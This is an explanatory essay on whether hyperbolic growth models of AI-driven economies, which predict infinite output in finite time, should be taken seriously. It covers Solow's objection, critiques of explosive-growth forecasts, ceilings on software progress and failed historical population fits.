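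Ord compares the equation for hyperbolic growth to the one for exponential growth. Bacteria in a dish multiply exponentially until food and space run short, and then their number levels off. The exponential equation has no upper limit, but biologists still use it for the early part of the curve. The full equation adds a term for crowding, which is tiny at first and dominates later. Ord thinks hyperbolic growth could likewise be a good model. It would probably fail sooner than an exponential model, but not necessarily at a lower level, since a hyperbola covers a huge range in a short time.

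Physicists are used to infinities like this. Newton's law of gravity implies that the force between two points becomes infinite when the distance between them reaches zero. Real objects have a size, so they collide first, and the infinity only shows that the formula for points no longer applies. On Ord's reading, the singularity likewise gives a date by which some effect missing from the model must take over. This modest claim fails if the hyperbola doesn't fit a substantial part of the path better than equally simple curves do.

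David Roodman reached a similar view in a 2020 post for the funder Open Philanthropy, after fitting a hyperbolic model to the history of world output. He cites the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who interpret such singularities as signs of an abrupt change of regime, similar to a phase transition. Roodman expects the change to be large but doesn't claim to know whether output would spike, plunge or do some of both.

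Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, lists infinite output among the objections to his own conclusion. He finds some of them partially convincing but still considers explosive growth plausible this century. He defines explosive growth as more than 30 percent a year, so a model that became inaccurate only at 50 percent would still have predicted it correctly. One of his three arguments does not use a growth model. World output growth first exceeded 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BC, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900, and he thinks it would be strange to rule out another increase after only 120 years of steady growth. An impossible implication of the equations does not weaken that argument, although the argument gives little idea of when another increase would come.

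The economists in the most thorough survey Davidson found were far more sceptical. All of them thought it 90 percent likely that growth in output per person would average less than 5 percent a year until 2100. But the survey gave them data only for the twentieth century, and it included no questions about explosive growth and no mention of advanced AI.

### Solow's objection

Robert Solow used the infinity to attack versions of the AK model, which some economists began using in the 1980s to explain steady growth. In *Perspectives on Growth Theory* (1994), he pointed out that steady growth in these models requires exactly constant returns to capital. If returns diminish even slightly, growth dies out. If they increase slightly, the stock of capital becomes infinite in finite time. He remarked that passing every bound "before Christmas" is quite different from passing every bound eventually.

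In his example, output is K^(1+h), with h equal to 0.05. A country with 20 percent more capital then produces a little over 21 percent more output, a difference from constant returns that economists might not be able to detect. The country invests 10 percent of its output, and its capital is worth about one year's output. The time until output becomes infinite is

T = (K/Y) / (s·h) = 1/(0.1 × 0.05) = 200 years

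This is the usual formula with h in place of ε, because capital starts out growing at 10 percent a year. Solow applied it to a country like Germany or France, and added that nobody should take such a calculation literally. He also argued against accepting the infinity but placing it a million years away. With his numbers, that would require h to be 0.00001, and he compared counting on returns that close to constant to believing in the tooth fairy.

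Two hundred years is somewhat short, since capital in Germany and France does not grow by 10 percent a year. If capital is worth three years' output, which is closer to the usual figure for rich countries, the estimate rises to 600 years. The argument still holds because it needs only some finite date.

Solow was criticizing a theory that needs h to be exactly zero, and models with AI workers do not need this. Their returns increase because ideas are nonrival and output can buy every other input. Solow preferred diminishing returns and thought the evidence favoured them, but that evidence comes from economies where output cannot buy workers. His argument therefore shows that steady growth is fragile, which the AI models also imply when the human population is constant. It also shows that an exponent too small to detect in the data can determine whether a model ever reaches infinity, so past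 output growth cannot settle whether one will.

### The case against explosive growth models

*The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, makes a broader criticism in response to Davidson and to Erdil and Besiroglu. It calls their results a trivial consequence of the AK model's knife edge, where an α slightly below one brings growth back to normal and an α slightly above one sends output to infinity. But the knife edge is no longer at α = 1 once the model includes research. A singularity then occurs whenever a·r + α exceeds one, and the essay itself notes that α can be as low as 0.68.

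The foundation's objection to the value of r is stronger. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that r stays at 0.32, however many AI researchers there are. The foundation expects r to fall towards zero as each extra researcher adds less, unless there is a major technological breakthrough. This is equivalent to β rising without limit. In the earlier example where β rose in proportion to A, an economy run by AI workers had a Type I explosion instead of a singularity, so if r does fall, growth could still accelerate without becoming infinite in finite time.

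The foundation also doubts that increasing returns in one business carry over to the whole economy. A pizzeria can use its profits to become better at making pizza, but customers eventually tire of pizza and want hamburgers, and better ways to make pizza may not help make those. As new products appear, research spreads across more of them. But even if the number of products grew as fast as the number of AI workers, an economy run by AI workers would still have a Type I explosion.

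The foundation itself forecasts a temporary speed-up. It relies on the economist Thomas Philippon, who finds that productivity rises by a constant amount each year, not by a constant percentage, and that the amount changes only when a technology like electricity arrives. AI would raise the amount again, and growth would be high until the economy had absorbed the technology. The foundation struggles to imagine sustained growth of 30 percent a year, even with cheap fusion power.

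If productivity rises by a constant amount each year, the model does not forecast infinite output in finite time. Suppose AI workers do every job, the economy invests 20 percent of its output, 5 percent of capital wears out each year, and productivity, A, starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.01 a year. Capital grows by 5 percent in the first year, by 15 percent a year after 50 years and by 25 percent a year after 100. Growth rises without limit, which is a Type I explosion, even though the growth rate of A falls the whole time. For growth to be temporary, some scarce input has to remain, such as people doing tasks that AI cannot do.

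### Assumptions that fail near the date

The equations assume that people invest a constant share of output, so consumption becomes infinite when output does. The foundation objects that people have only 24 hours in a day and senses that can take in only so much. A collector who owns hundreds of cars doesn't drive hundreds of times as much. If consumption levels off, the invested share cannot stay constant. People might invest everything they don't consume, which would make the singularity come sooner, or they might stop wanting more output, which would end the acceleration. The foundation expects overproduction and collapsing profits if the owners of capital spend all their income on more capital. This argument assumes that only people count as final consumers. Roodman suggests that economic accounts a century from now may include the welfare of artificial minds, which could greatly outnumber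 people.

Institutions would also have to keep working. Courts, regulators and local governments now deal with economies that grow by a few percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu cite China's growth of around 10 percent a year as a precedent for rapid change, but the foundation replies that China started from a much lower base and was catching up with existing technology. It likens this to the difference between accelerating from 0 to 60 miles an hour in four seconds, which a driver survives, and from 60 to 600 in the same time, which would kill the driver. With growth of 100 percent a year, a factory that took two years to approve would open in an economy more than seven times as large as the one it was designed for.

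#### Incentives to innovate

The share of resources spent on research may also change. In Aghion and colleagues' model of creative destruction, an invention earns profits only until the next one displaces it, so human research becomes less profitable as inventions speed up.

If each invention raises productivity by 10 percent and productivity grows by 10 percent a year, an invention stays ahead of the next one for about 11 months. At 100 percent growth a year, it stays ahead for five weeks, and at 1,000 percent, for three and a half days.

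Profits persist because someone always owns the best technology, and faster replacement divides the same share of output among more inventions. A company whose AI workers do all its research can keep doing research if the cost of an invention, relative to the size of the economy, falls as quickly as the time the invention stays ahead. This is harder when one step needs people, because wages tend to rise with the economy and a person can complete only so many steps a year. Creative destruction therefore threatens growth most when people remain essential to research. Governments and charities could pay for the human step, as they already do for much of basic science.

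Faster copying could also break the model's assumption that every idea becomes available to everyone immediately. Aghion and colleagues speculate that AI might learn to imitate any new technology almost at once, so that inventors would keep their work secret instead of patenting it. But they also mention that if machines do the imitating, human researchers would be free to invent new kinds of product, and ideas might become easier to find.

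#### Power laws without a ceiling

Ord points out that diminishing returns in the idea production function can slow progress but never stop it, and that this is a by-product of the chosen formula. He lists several ceilings that the formula leaves out. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and could not predict a chaotic system far ahead. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best possible algorithm. A new kind of chip or algorithm could lift the last two ceilings, but progress might stall before anyone finds one.

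A ceiling is easy to add to the software loop. If M is the highest level that software quality can reach, the equation becomes

dA/dt = c · A^(1+ε) · (1 − A/M)

When A is at 1 percent of the ceiling, the new factor slows progress by only 1 percent, so the curve is still almost a hyperbola. The table uses the same central values as before (λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 and an initial growth rate that would double software quality in 4.5 months). Its figures come from solving this equation and are not published estimates.

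| Most that software can improve | Fastest progress, compared with the start | Months until progress is fastest |
|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 2.7 times | 13 |
| 1,000-fold | 6.5 times | 15 |
| 10,000-fold | 16 times | 16 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 96 times | 17 |

After the peak, progress slows and eventually stops. The tenfold acceleration that Chan and colleagues estimate requires room for software to improve roughly 3,000-fold, which would take a little over four years if software quality kept doubling every 4.5 months. The estimate therefore does not depend on software coming anywhere near infinity, but it does depend on a quantity that nobody has measured. The last row is also unrealistic because software quality would have to double every day and a half, which the generation time of AI models would prevent.

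#### Fixed physical inputs

A physical input in fixed supply, such as land or a mineral, lowers α. With β at 3.1, AI workers doing all the research and capital initially growing by 10 percent a year, a fixed input that accounts for 5 percent of production moves the singularity from 41 years to 49. At 20 percent it moves to 108 years, and at one third there is no singularity. An input that production uses up is worse for growth than a fixed one. In one of Roodman's simulations, economic activity depletes natural resources faster than sunlight restores them, and output takes off, then collapses as the resources plunge. Roodman hopes this run is unrealistic, because people can change their behaviour while the simulation's parameters stay fixed. The run still shows that a model can reproduce the acceleration of the past without ending in infinity.

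### Infinities that do no harm

Some quantities can reach infinity without anything impossible happening. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure of how long a system runs before it makes a mistake.

Suppose an AI system fails at 10 percent of its tasks, and its failure rate falls by one percentage point a month. On average it fails once every 10 tasks at the start, once every 20 after five months and once every 100 after nine. After ten months it no longer fails, and the number of tasks per failure is infinite. This number follows the hyperbolic equation exactly, with ε equal to one and an initial growth rate of 10 percent a month. Yet reliability has only risen from 90 to 100 percent.

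Physicists call an infinity of this kind a coordinate singularity, because it comes from how they measure something. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained an infinity at its edge, the event horizon, and another at its centre. Physicists took decades to show that a change of coordinates removes only the one at the edge.

The same caution applies to a popular measure of AI progress. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete with a 50% success rate. Ord notes that this time horizon could become infinite if a model grew perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test. The model might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and another model might solve harder problems with much less computing power.

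Changing the measure makes an infinity harmless only if the new measure takes a finite value that the world can reach. Taking the logarithm of A does not help, because the logarithm becomes infinite on the same date as A. The reciprocal does stay finite. In the software loop, A is the number of AI workers that a unit of computing power can run, so 1/A is the computing power that each worker needs, and it reaches zero when A reaches infinity. A system can have a failure rate of zero, but no AI worker can run on zero computing power, so this singularity is not harmless.

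Even a completed singularity in efficiency would not make AI better than people at everything. Ord observes that much recent progress comes from training on tasks where a computer can check the answer. On tasks without such a check, performance may level off however much computing power is available.

Output is a harder case. If the foundation is right that there is a limit to how good a person's life can be, infinite output might correspond to a finite level of well-being, much as infinite time between failures corresponds to 100 percent reliability. But output also includes houses, vehicles and power stations, which need material and energy whether or not anyone enjoys them. The foundation offers another resolution, in which people live in virtual worlds where luxuries require only electricity. The production of ordinary goods would then collapse instead of becoming infinite.

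### Two fits to the historical record

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population data. Their curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026, a Friday, which Roodman takes as evidence that they were joking. Li and colleagues noted in October 2026 that the date was a month away and world population was still finite.

On the fitted curve, population is inversely proportional to the time left before the singularity, so its growth rate is one divided by the number of years left. That gives about 1.7 percent in 1968 and 3.7 percent in 2000. The actual growth rate peaked at 2.1 percent in 1968 and has since fallen by half. The curve failed because people stopped turning higher incomes into more surviving children, which broke the link from output to population in models such as Kremer's.

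The break appeared later in the size of the population. Continuing the curve from Kremer's figure of 3.0 billion for 1960 gives 4.3 billion for 1980, close to the actual 4.45 billion, but 7.5 billion for 2000, when the actual population was about 6.1 billion. On 7 October 2026, 37 days before it reaches infinity, the curve gives about two trillion people, a number that would double within the next 19 days. The real population is a little over eight billion.

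This precedent counts against the more comfortable version of the breakdown reading, in which the model holds until shortly before the date. The population curve failed 58 years before its predicted date, when growth was only 2 percent a year. A model can explain the past well, and one of its causal links can still break before anything dramatic happens. Nobody could have inferred the break from the shape of the curve, which had fitted for centuries.

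Roodman applied the idea to world output, using estimates from 10,000 BC to 2019. He added random shocks to the hyperbolic equation, partly in the hope that they would make the infinity possible instead of inevitable, but the model still gives a probability of only 1 in 10^69 that output never explodes. Starting from the 2019 level of output, the median date of the explosion is 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years on either side.

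That tiny probability accounts for chance within the model but not for the possibility that the model is wrong. Roodman's own checks suggest that the model is at least incomplete. When he fitted it only to data up to 1700, output in 1820 was higher than in 95 percent of the simulated histories. The model also underpredicted the figures for 1870 and 1913. Since 1990, however, growth has been slower and steadier than the earlier record implied.

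Output has recently grown much more slowly than Roodman's line towards 2047 implies. The line passes through $500 trillion in 2037 and $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046, measured in 1990 dollars, which makes ε about 0.56. On that line, output would have been growing by 6.4 percent a year in 2019 and would have risen by two thirds between 2019 and 2026. Actual output doubled between 2000 and 2019, an average growth rate of about 3.7 percent a year, and has risen by far less than two thirds since then.

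Roodman acknowledges that the slowdown could be permanent or only a pause. The population record might suggest that it is permanent, because the same demographic transition affected both population and output. However, the argument for explosive growth from AI depends on AI workers restoring the link that the transition broke, not on the old trend having continued. A fit to past output cannot show whether they will restore it.

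### What survives if growth hits a limit

Removing the infinity still leaves a long period of acceleration, if the equations hold long enough. In the earlier example, AI workers do everything, β is 3.1 and capital starts out growing by 10 percent a year, so ε is 0.244 and the singularity is 41 years away. If capital can never grow faster than some maximum rate, for example because factories take time to build, the economy follows the original path until it reaches this limit and then grows exponentially. The figures in the table are calculated from the formula for ε and are not a forecast.

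| Fastest possible growth of K | Years until the limit | K by then | K in year 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 0 | Unchanged | 60-fold |
| 20% | 20.5 | 17-fold | 1,000-fold |
| 30% | 27 | 90-fold | 5,500-fold |
| 100% | 37 | 12,600-fold | 760,000-fold |
| No limit | Never | – | Infinite |

If capital growth stops rising once it reaches 30 percent a year, the economy has no singularity. In year 41, when the original equation implies infinite capital, the economy's capital is still about 90 times as large as it would have been with steady growth of 10 percent. Growth passes Davidson's 30 percent threshold after 27 years, 14 years before the singularity in the original equation.

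The row for 100 percent growth is less secure than it looks, because energy could run short first. By year 37, output has risen about 126,000-fold, but the sunlight reaching Earth amounts to only about 9,000 times the energy that people now use. If the economy started at the size of today's world economy and kept using energy at today's rate per unit of output, it would run short around year 34, when capital was growing by about 60 percent a year. To reach 100 percent growth without leaving the planet, it would have to cut energy use per unit of output to about a fourteenth of today's level.

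The table also assumes that growth accelerates smoothly until it reaches the limit. If a link in this economy had broken as early as the one between income and births did, capital would have grown by little more than 10 percent a year throughout, and the first row would apply.
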